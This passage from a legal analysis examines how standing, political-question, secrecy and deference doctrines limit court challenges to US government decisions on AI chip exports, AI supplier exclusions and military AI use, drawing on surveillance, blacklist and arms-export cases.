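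*Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) is a good example of his warning. Congress had passed a law allowing American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy named Menachem Zivotofsky, because Presidents had long declined to take a position on who was sovereign in Jerusalem. Lower courts called the dispute a political question. The Supreme Court sent it back, since a judge did not have to decide the status of Jerusalem in order to decide whether the law was constitutional. (The boy lost in the end. In 2015 the justices held that the law intruded on the President's power to recognise foreign governments.)

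The political question doctrine barred the suit in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010). In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that President Bill Clinton had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners sued, saying he was mistaken. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because deciding it would have required the court to judge whether the attack was justified. The court said it could still decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act.

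Courts can review most decisions on AI chips and suppliers more easily than a missile strike, because officials make those decisions under detailed statutes. A court can decide whether Congress allowed BIS to charge for a licence, since that is a legal question. Courts would leave the President to judge whether the United States is safer if China can buy H200 chips, so a lawsuit framed around that question would invite dismissal. A challenge to the military's choice of targets with the help of an AI model would be close to *El-Shifa*.

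### Security judgments and secret evidence

Even when a court can hear a case, the judge may defer to security officials so heavily that the hearing does not affect the outcome. Government lawyers usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) for this deference. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not second-guess the denial. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are poorly placed to predict who might compromise secrets. They added that Congress could provide otherwise.

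AI developers need cleared staff for classified work, so an official could keep a developer out of that work by withdrawing clearances instead of designating it a supply-chain risk. A court would be much less likely to examine the reasons for a withdrawal than for a designation. The developer could argue that the withdrawal punished it for its speech, but courts have not settled how far *Egan* allows such claims.

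Outside security clearances, *Egan* supports deference rather than a complete bar on review, and judges disagree about how much deference is due. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The California judge, who was reviewing a separate designation under a different statute, also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she found no articulable reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage.

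The D.C. Circuit's approach may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence even from an injured plaintiff. A B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and the judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the claim succeeds, the plaintiff cannot use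 the evidence, however much she needs it, and the judge dismisses the case if the parties cannot litigate it without that evidence.

The widows in *Reynolds* settled. The accident report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance, and the families said it contained no secret to protect. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005. The episode gives judges a fair reason to read a document before accepting the government's claim that it is secret, although *Reynolds* does not always require them to.

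A firm that contests its own exclusion may not face the privilege. In the California case, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. Someone harmed by the use of a model in a classified operation would be in a worse position, because the evidence of what the model did would probably be secret.

### What a winning plaintiff gets

A plaintiff who wins may still get an order that helps nobody else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), district judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789, because the English courts on which Congress modelled that power had issued nothing like them. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should not extend an injunction to everyone else.

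The majority left class actions available and expressly declined to decide whether the APA lets a court vacate a rule. An injunction orders officials not to apply a rule, whereas vacatur cancels the rule for everyone. Lower courts have vacated rules for decades, relying on the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful agency action, but government lawyers have argued that the phrase means something narrower. Even where vacatur is available, a judge may withhold it. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had followed a faulty procedure when it labelled the Chinese technology company Hesai a Chinese military company, but the court sent the decision back for correction without cancelling the label.

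Because ECRA excludes the APA, a plaintiff who defeats BIS has no claim to vacatur under the APA. A chip buyer who proved that the 25 percent charge was unlawful might win an order protecting only itself, while other buyers went on paying. But some orders cannot benefit one person alone. The *CASA* majority gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. A court can help her only by having the music turned down, which helps the whole street. Similarly, if a rival chipmaker persuaded a court that a licence was unlawful, the judge would have to stop the shipment. That would also benefit people who feared what the buyer would do with the chips, even though they had no standing themselves.

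### Whether the limits are justified

Judges know much less than officials about most of what goes into these decisions. Assessing whether a shipment of chips would help the Chinese military requires intelligence reports, predictions of how other governments will react, and guesses about a technology that changes within months. A judge who wrongly allows an export cannot recall the chips. Voters can punish a President for a bad security decision but cannot remove a federal judge. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He thinks the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its model. He accepts, though, that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review.

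The argument works well for predictions about security but poorly for clear statutory commands, because a judge needs no intelligence briefing to decide whether a payment is a fee. Yet more than seven years after Congress enacted ECRA's ban on fees, the Congressional Research Service could find no judicial decision interpreting it. In the Texas case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the storage licence was unlawful and that the question was not hard. The Supreme Court majority said that history and precedent significantly supported the commission, but it did not decide the point. Yeatman (2025), in *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas*, calls it a "meaty legal question".

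Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, made a related objection in *El-Shifa* (2010). He agreed that the factory's owners should lose, but he thought that courts favor the President when they treat a statutory dispute as a political question. A President accused of breaking a law passed by Congress then wins without a ruling on whether he broke it.

The gap in deference between export cases and ordinary agency cases has probably grown. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and Katsas described the ultra vires test as even more deferential. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges in APA cases to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court based that ruling on the APA, and ECRA excludes APA review, so a court may still accept BIS's reading of a statute where it would reject a similar reading from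 most other agencies.

Limits that depend on facts are weaker still. If Congress allows an export only when it poses no serious risk, an official can satisfy the statute by declaring that the risk is not serious. On Katsas's approach, no court will check the evidence. Courts can in principle enforce clear commands if someone with standing sues. The most serious loss is in cases where a statute is slightly ambiguous or the official's reasons are plainly bad, which would often succeed under ordinary APA review.

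| Barrier | AI decision it affects most | Claim that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agency discretion (*Chaney*, *Webster*) | Not enforcing a safety rule | Congress required enforcement, or the decision violates the Constitution |
| The President is not an agency (*Franklin*, *Dalton*) | Executive orders and proclamations on AI | A suit against the officials who carry out the order, on the ground that it is unconstitutional or that Congress granted no such power |
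| ECRA's exclusion of the APA | Chip export licences and licensing rules | A constitutional claim, or an ultra vires claim based on a clear and specific prohibition |
| FASCSA's single route to court | Excluding an AI supplier | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Arms Export Control Act | Listing an AI product as a defence article | The product does not fit the listed description |
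| Political questions | Military operations that use AI | A purely legal question about the government's authority |
| Deference on security (*Egan*) | Clearances and supplier exclusions | A constitutional claim, though its scope is unsettled for clearances, or proof that the record does not support the finding |
| State secrets | Classified uses of a model | A claim that the plaintiff can prove with unclassified evidence |
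| Limits on relief (*CASA*) | A rule or charge that affects many firms | A class action, vacatur where the APA applies, or an order that cannot help the plaintiff without helping others |

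## What past national-security lawsuits show

Few lawsuits over frontier AI have concluded, so the best evidence of how these rules work in practice comes from older cases about surveillance, blacklists and weapons. People who only suspected that a secret programme affected them rarely got into court. Firms that the government had publicly named got into court easily, but often won only a fairer procedure, after which the government made the same decision again. American courts refused to hear campaigners' challenges to arms exports, while British and Dutch courts ruled on them.

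### Secret programmes

In 2008 Congress made it easier for the government to collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad by no longer requiring officials to show a judge that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. American lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the day the law passed, because their work involved talking to the kind of foreigners the government was likely to monitor. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, said officials had intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients under the earlier law.

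In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge a 2008 surveillance law. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the injury the plaintiffs feared depended on a series of guesses. Officials would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, and do so under the 2008 law instead of another power. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, would have to approve. The interception would then have to succeed and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

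In a footnote, the majority conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. It thought the plaintiffs would fail that test too and did not decide whether the two tests differ.

The plaintiffs also argued that the risk was already costing them money, because they avoided some calls and emails and would have to travel to speak to people in person. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, Alito wrote, quoting a lower-court judge, they could lower the standard "for the price of a plane ticket". A ticket might have helped the wildlife groups in *Lujan* by showing that a visit was close, but here it would have shown only that the traveller was worried. The Court used the same idea again in the mifepristone case.

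Justice Breyer (2013), dissenting in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, thought the interceptions were about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts, because the government had the motive and the technology and had monitored such people before. In 2011 the government made 1,676 applications to the surveillance court and withdrew two. The court approved the rest, modifying 30. Breyer also recalled that the Court had once let landlords challenge a rent ordinance without proof that they would raise rents enough to trigger it, that tenants would object, or that officials would side with the tenants.

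Breyer had the stronger argument about probability, because it is odd to call a court's approval guesswork when that court hardly ever refuses. The majority's better point was that the plaintiffs had to connect their injury to the 2008 law, since the government could have used other powers. Breyer replied that some of the people the plaintiffs spoke to were not foreign agents, so the older law would not have covered them.

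The plaintiffs could not prove any of this because the list of targets was secret. At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting their communications. Alito rejected the idea, partly because a terrorist could then learn whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. That risk is real, but rejecting private disclosure lets the government decide who has the evidence to sue it.

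The Supreme Court denied that its ruling had put the 2008 law beyond review. It noted that the surveillance court examined the procedures, that a communications company could challenge an order to assist, and that the government had to notify any defendant against whom it used the intercepted material. But the Justice Department first gave a defendant that notice under the law in October 2013, eight months after the ruling and more than five years after Congress passed the law.

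A leak in June 2013 changed what plaintiffs could prove. *The Guardian* published a secret order that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had copied. It directed the telephone company Verizon to hand over its call records every day, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* (2015) recounts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within days.

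In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the ACLU had standing. The judges wrote that the plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had collected their records, as quoted in the blog emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015). They also rejected the government's argument that Congress had barred the suit, and allowed a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Section 215 covered records relevant to an authorised investigation, and the Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that the government had failed to show that everybody's records were relevant.

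The ACLU still did not get an order to stop the programme. The statute was due to expire within weeks, and the judges left the matter to Congress. Judge Robert Sack, concurring in *ACLU v. Clapper*, noted that Congress could in effect overrule the decision because it rested on a statute, not the Constitution. In June 2015 Congress voted to end bulk collection after a 180-day transition. The Second Circuit refused the ACLU's request to halt collection in the meantime because Congress had now authorised it for that period, Lawfare (2015) reported. The programme did end, but the leak, the ruling and the expiry date all put pressure on Congress at once, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed.

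Disclosure helped plaintiffs less against the law challenged in *Clapper*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the government's interception of internet traffic under that 2008 law, relying on documents that had become public since 2013. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Wikimedia had plausibly alleged standing. But in 2021 the same court ended the case because the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

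A lawsuit over targeted killing failed for a different reason, because the person at risk had not sued himself. Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen and Muslim cleric whom the government linked to al-Qaeda, was hiding in Yemen when newspapers reported that he was on official lists of people to kill. His father asked a court to forbid the killing unless his son posed an imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. The government neither confirmed nor denied that it had authorised the killing.

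In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates dismissed a father's suit over the government's alleged decision to kill his son, an American in hiding abroad. Bates acknowledged that it was perplexing for the government to need a judge's approval to monitor an American's communications abroad, yet maintain that no judge could examine a decision to kill him. But he held that the father could not sue as his son's "next friend", someone who acts for a person unable to come to court. Bates reasoned that the son could have presented himself peacefully at the American embassy, and could probably have instructed lawyers over the internet while in hiding. The father also had not shown that his son wanted the case brought.

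Bates added that parts of the case raised political questions, and he acknowledged the "somewhat unsettling nature" of that conclusion, according to *Judge Bates Dismisses Al-Aulaqi Case* (2010), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010), on the same blog, made a sharper criticism. Al-Aulaqi at least knew from the newspapers that he might be a target, but someone whose name officials keep secret does not know that there is anything to contest. One reader fairly replied that the post ran the standing and political-question rulings together, but the point about secrecy holds under either ruling.

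An American drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and another killed his sixteen-year-old son two weeks later. The boy's grandfather, who had been the wrong plaintiff in the first suit, sued again for damages. In 2014 a different judge in Washington decided that she could hear the claims but that the law gave him no damages remedy against the officials. This outcome makes it harder to accept Kavanaugh's argument in the tyre case that people who cannot sue in advance can sue afterwards.

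### Firms that the government has named

A company on a published blacklist does not have these problems of proof, because the government has announced the injury. The interesting question is what the company gets if it wins.

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small firms in Oregon in March 2012 to build wind farms. One site was near a base where the Navy trained drone pilots. Ralls had not notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, and was not required to. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to clear the sites within 14 days and sell the projects within 90 (Martin 2015, *CFIUS*). The statute he acted under expressly barred courts from reviewing such an order.

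The D.C. Circuit still reviewed part of the case. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, explains that the judges allowed a constitutional claim, an exception the Supreme Court had also made in *Webster*. They would not examine the President's judgment that the purchase was dangerous, but they did examine the procedure that led to it. Ralls already owned the companies, so the Constitution did not let the government take them without due process. Under *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government must at least tell an affected company about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond to that evidence. The government may withhold classified evidence.

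The government then handed over 3,487 pages of documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of Chinese Investment*. The order to sell stayed in force throughout. When Ralls proposed to sell assets worth $6 million for $50,000, the judge refused to allow it, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The two sides settled in 2015. Ralls still had to sell the wind farms, but it could choose the buyer, the business magazine fDi Intelligence reported. It could also use its affiliate's Chinese turbines in its other American projects.

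The law firm Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* gives a plausible explanation of why the government settled a case it was likely to win. CFIUS had begun issuing orders during reviews without the President's signature, and many lawyers doubted that it had the power to do so. The threat of such an order gave CFIUS leverage over every company it negotiated with. Further litigation might have produced a ruling on whether it could issue them, so the government had a reason to settle first.

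Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household electronics, did better. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Defense labelled it a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the designation in March. The department had based it chiefly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. Contreras noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He also doubted that grave security interests were at stake, since the department had hardly used its power to make such designations for almost twenty years. In May the government agreed to remove the designation.

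Xiaomi won on the evidence, which the APA allowed the judge to examine. The judges in Ralls could consider only the procedure. That difference is probably the main reason the decision against Xiaomi was undone and Ralls had to sell.

Hesai, a Chinese company, makes sensors that help cars drive themselves. The Pentagon put it on a successor to the Xiaomi list in 2024, then withdrew the listing during the lawsuit and immediately issued a new one with additional reasons. A district judge found the evidence sufficient. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed on due process alone and did not rule on Hesai's challenge to the evidence (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026).

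The government argued that Hesai's claim was premature because the company could not name a contract or grant it had lost. The judges replied that losing the right to compete was itself the deprivation, regardless of what Hesai would have won. They also did not accept that the Pentagon's failure to show Hesai the unclassified evidence first was harmless. Hesai had not shown what it would have said in response, but the judges would not presume that its answer would have made no difference. National security did not by itself justify skipping this step. The government would have needed a specific reason why advance notice to a publicly traded company that already knew it was a target would do damage.

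Hesai nevertheless stayed on the list. The judges sent the 2024 listing back to the Pentagon for a better procedure without cancelling it. The Pentagon had listed the company again in June 2026, this time publishing its reasons, and the judges thought this weakened the case for cancelling the 2024 listing, since doing so would have achieved little.

Other listed companies keep suing. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), brought by the drone maker DJI and decided four days before Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit held that a renewed listing does not by itself end a challenge to the old one. Otherwise the Pentagon, which publishes the list every year, could avoid a ruling in any lawsuit by renewing the listing before the case was decided. In the same month, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the label with a scarlet letter in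 *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) and noted that Congress had created the list partly to warn others away from the companies on it. Standing hardly comes up in these cases because the injuries are so obvious.

The procedural victories have some value, because a firm that sees the evidence can correct mistakes and an official who must write down reasons may drop a weak case. But no court ruled that the government was wrong about Ralls or Hesai, and neither company escaped the decision it had sued over.

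### Arms exports in three legal systems

A licence to export weapons is the closest parallel to a licence for AI chips. The government allows a sale that both the seller and the buyer want, and the people at risk live in a third country. Campaign groups have challenged such licences in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

In late 2020 the New York Center for Foreign Policy Affairs, a think tank, sued the State Department over the sale of F-35 fighter jets, drones and munitions to the United Arab Emirates for about $23 billion. It argued that the department had not given the reasoned explanation that the APA requires. The federal district court in Washington dismissed the case for lack of standing, so it never considered whether the explanation was adequate. (The sale stalled anyway, because the Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021.)

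People harmed directly can also lose in American courts. In 2023, Palestinians and Palestinian Americans, some of whom had lost relatives in Gaza, sued President Biden over military aid to Israel. Their claim to an injury was much stronger than a think tank's would be. A federal judge in California found it plausible that Israel's conduct amounted to genocide, but he dismissed the case as a political question in January 2024, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that July.

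British courts ask only whether a claimant has a "sufficient interest", and they interpret that phrase broadly. In 1981 Lord Diplock, a senior judge, wrote that it would be a "grave lacuna" in the law if outdated technical rules stopped a pressure group or a single public-spirited taxpayer from bringing unlawful conduct to a court's attention. In 1994 judges let a campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenge British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, and it won. One of their reasons for hearing the group was that no other responsible challenger was likely to come forward, which American courts do not accept as a reason to grant standing.

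Standing was therefore no obstacle when the Campaign Against Arms Trade contested licences for weapons that Saudi Arabia could use in Yemen. Under the British criteria, ministers had to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of the laws of war. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had never tried to decide whether the Saudi-led coalition had already committed such violations. Part of the hearing was secret, and the security-cleared lawyers who represented the campaign in that part could not tell it what they had seen. This procedure is an alternative to the American practice of dismissing a case when the evidence is too sensitive.

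The judges told ministers to decide again but did not forbid the sales. The government promised to grant no new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen until ministers had made the new decision. In July 2020 ministers concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, and licensing resumed. The campaign sued again over the new decision and lost in 2023.

A second British case, brought by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, was more awkward for the government because ministers themselves had decided in September 2024 there was a clear risk that Israel would use British equipment in serious violations in Gaza. They suspended about 30 licences but exempted parts for the F-35, because British manufacturers supply a shared pool that serves every country flying the jet, and ministers thought stopping the supply would damage the defence of allies. The High Court dismissed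 the case in June 2025. It held that ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters, had to decide whether Britain should pull out of the programme, and that a court could not.

Dutch law lets associations and foundations sue to protect the interests of other people. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations used it to challenge the supply of F-35 parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands. A lower court rejected the claim in December 2023. In February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the laws of war, and gave the government seven days to stop the exports. It held that the government could not weigh this risk against Dutch relations with allies.

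In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal judges should have left the assessment of risk to the minister, and gave the minister six weeks to reconsider the licence. The ban, which had been in force for nearly twenty months, stayed in place during that time. This is much more than American campaigners have achieved. But Dutch parts could still reach Israel through the United States, and another Dutch court had declined to stop this.

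| Case | Did the group get past standing? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York Center (US) | No | Standing |
| Campaign Against Arms Trade, 2019 (Britain) | Yes | Ministers had not considered past violations |
| Al-Haq, 2025 (Britain) | Yes | The choice belonged to ministers, not judges |
| Oxfam Novib and others, 2025 (Netherlands) | Yes | The minister, not the court, must assess the risk |

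Broad standing rules got the groups a hearing, but judges still had to decide how far to question ministers about foreign policy. Their answers resembled the American doctrines of political questions and deference. Neither country's highest ruling replaced the minister's estimate of the danger with a judge's.

Challengers who lose at the later stage still achieve more than those who lose at the earlier one. The Campaign Against Arms Trade's case forced British ministers to address a question they had avoided and led to a pause of about a year. Al-Haq lost, but the government had to explain in court why it was exempting the F-35 from its own finding of risk. The American think tank, by contrast, got no answer to its complaint about missing reasons. The British and Dutch approach also has drawbacks, since a company may lose a contract during a delay that ends in the same licence, and allies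 who rely on a supply of parts may look for other suppliers.

### Whether an unchallengeable decision is a defect

American judges have known for decades that strict standing rules can leave nobody able to challenge some government acts in court. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer argued that the Constitution required a public account of the CIA's spending. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he lacked standing. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring the claim, and thought this supported the view that the Constitution left the subject to Congress and ultimately to the voters. In *Clapper* the Court repeated that the absence of any other plaintiff "is not a reason to find standing", and added that it had often found no standing in cases about intelligence and foreign affairs.

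Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, gave the fullest defence of this position in a 1983 article, *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities against the majority. If an official fails to carry out a law that benefits everybody, the majority is harmed, and it can protect itself at the next election. Scalia accepted that officials would then sometimes let laws lapse, and he approved of this. Laws against Sunday trading had faded in many places because officials stopped enforcing them, and he did not want one person to be able to revive such laws by suing.

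Critics deny that the Constitution requires any of this. William Fletcher, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Structure of Standing* (1988) that courts only pretend "injury" is a neutral fact. A person sincerely distressed by a government act has been injured in the ordinary sense, so a judge who says she has no injury is really deciding that the law does not protect that interest. Fletcher thought judges should ask openly whether the statute or constitutional clause at issue gives the plaintiff a right to enforce it. Under his approach, some plaintiffs who now lose would win, and others would lose for a reason that Congress could see and change.

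Cass Sunstein, another law professor, disputed the history behind the modern rule in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). English and early American courts let private people sue over public wrongs that had not harmed them, sometimes for a share of the penalty. He concluded that the Constitution required only that some law give the plaintiff a right to sue. He also objected that the rule favours the companies a law restricts over the people it is meant to protect.

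Part of this disagreement is about what courts are for, which no lawsuit can settle. Another part is a prediction that voters and Congress will correct officials when judges do not, and the record gives some evidence about that. Congress twice extended the statute used to collect telephone records in bulk while most voters did not know about that use, and it took two years after the leak to end the collection. Richardson had argued that he could not do his job as a voter without the information he was asking for. Congress did not require officials to publish even the total intelligence budget every year until 2007, and the CIA's own budget is still secret.

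So Scalia's argument is much weaker for secret decisions than for public ones. Voters' silence about neglected Sunday trading laws is a kind of consent because they know about the neglect and can demand enforcement, but they have not consented to a programme they do not know about. Scalia would presumably reply that Congress can require disclosure by law, so secrecy is also a choice of the elected branches, but that relies on legislators knowing enough to ask for disclosure.

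The critics' argument also has a gap, because the British and Dutch cases suggest that giving more people standing does not make judges more willing to overrule the government on security. If an American court heard the think tank's case about the F-35s, it might well defer to the State Department on everything except whether its reasons were adequate. The two sides therefore differ less in practice than they do on the Constitution. Their disagreement would matter mostly in cases where officials had skipped a required step, ignored a plain legal command or given no reasons.

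### What carries over to AI

Some decisions on AI are also secret. BIS does not publish individual licences, and the armed forces classify many of their uses of models. Someone who sued over a feared licence or military use would start, like the *Clapper* plaintiffs, without evidence that the government had made the decision. However, officials usually announce the withdrawal of a safety rule, and a supplier learns when it has been excluded.

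A leaked chip licence would help a plaintiff much less than the leaked telephone-records order helped the ACLU. The Second Circuit treated the collection of a customer's records as an injury to that customer, so one published order was enough to prove the ACLU's injury. A leaked licence would show that a shipment was authorised, and perhaps where it went, but not who would be hurt, because any harm would depend on what the buyer did with the chips.

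The problem of diffuse harm applies almost fully to AI cases. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were in some ways better placed than people who fear AI, because they could at least name the clients and contacts who made them likely to be overheard. The causal chain differs in a way that may help AI plaintiffs. In *Clapper*, the uncertain steps were mostly government choices that the plaintiffs knew nothing about. In an AI case, some steps are commercial choices, and since the 2025 fuel case judges may infer that a company that pays for chips will use them. But common sense does not establish that somebody will then misuse the resulting model.

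The cases about named firms apply most directly to AI suppliers. A developer that the government labels a security risk loses the right to compete for contracts, as Hesai did, and can expect a court to require notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic's California judge found a due process violation of this kind. The cases apply less directly to a chip exporter that BIS turns down. A refused licence does not label the exporter disloyal, and it blocks a sale the firm hoped to make, whereas Ralls had already bought its wind farms. Xiaomi's success on the evidence depended on the APA, and Congress has barred APA challenges to decisions under ECRA.

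The British and Dutch arms cases suggest that a more generous standing rule would not be enough to let people contest chip exports successfully. The challengers in both cases relied on a published rule that ministers must refuse a licence when there is a clear risk of serious violations, and on a record of air strikes that investigators had already examined. Someone challenging a chip licence would have neither a comparable rule nor a comparable record. She could probably establish standing in London or The Hague, but a judge would then ask what evidence showed that this buyer would do something dangerous with the chips. She would struggle to answer on present evidence, and the minister's view would prevail.

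## Export licences for AI chips

BIS will consider a sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese customer on its merits only if the application meets the conditions BIS set out in the Federal Register (2026). The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans. Its total shipments of the model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment. BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the application.

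Export licences for AI chips are not made public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read the first licence for Nvidia's H200 chips in March 2026 and warned that it endangered national security, but disclosure rules kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

### When BIS refuses

An exporter that is refused a licence loses a sale, which courts would readily accept as an injury. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

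An exporter that is refused a licence will have difficulty finding a legal claim. Congress has barred review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and nothing in the Export Control Reform Act requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve a particular sale. The company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but a court will probably not help unless BIS refused the licence for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing the company for criticising the President.

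A foreign buyer denied chips is worse placed. It has the same difficulty, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese buyer would also have trouble with causation, because Beijing controls imports. When China admitted the first H200s in August 2026, for ByteDance and Tencent, it approved deliveries case by case, and most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

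Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known successful challenge to export licensing. In the early 1990s, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, not sell it. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so a licence to publish it was in effect a licence to speak. The First Amendment allows such a scheme only with clear criteria, firm time limits and prompt review by a court. The export rules had none of these, so the bar on judicial review, which defeats most exporters' challenges, helped Bernstein win.

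The precedent has limited weight. The full Ninth Circuit set aside the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court ruled again. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code and left open the status of compiled programs, which people do not normally read.

An AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, look more like a compiled program. If BIS barred a researcher from publishing a model's weights, she would have standing and a constitutional claim, but she would have to persuade a court that weights are speech, an argument Nvidia cannot make about a chip.

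### How the payments came about

The administration reversed the H20 halt in July 2025, three months after imposing it, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The 15 percent payment became public only in August. President Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded him to accept less.

The government put very little of this bargain in writing. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not state the payment as a condition. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune (2025) reported. Not much money can have changed hands. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July, and only about $50 million worth in total in the next quarter, according to a summary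 of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Even if all of those chips went to China, 15 percent would have been $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share. This time the government used two formal documents. On 14 January 2026 he signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), that put a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. BIS's new licensing rule took effect the next day. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the rule requires testing in the United States, so an H200 bound for China has to enter the country first, and Customs collects the duty when it arrives.

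Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports were still "minimal". Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty would have been about $600 million.

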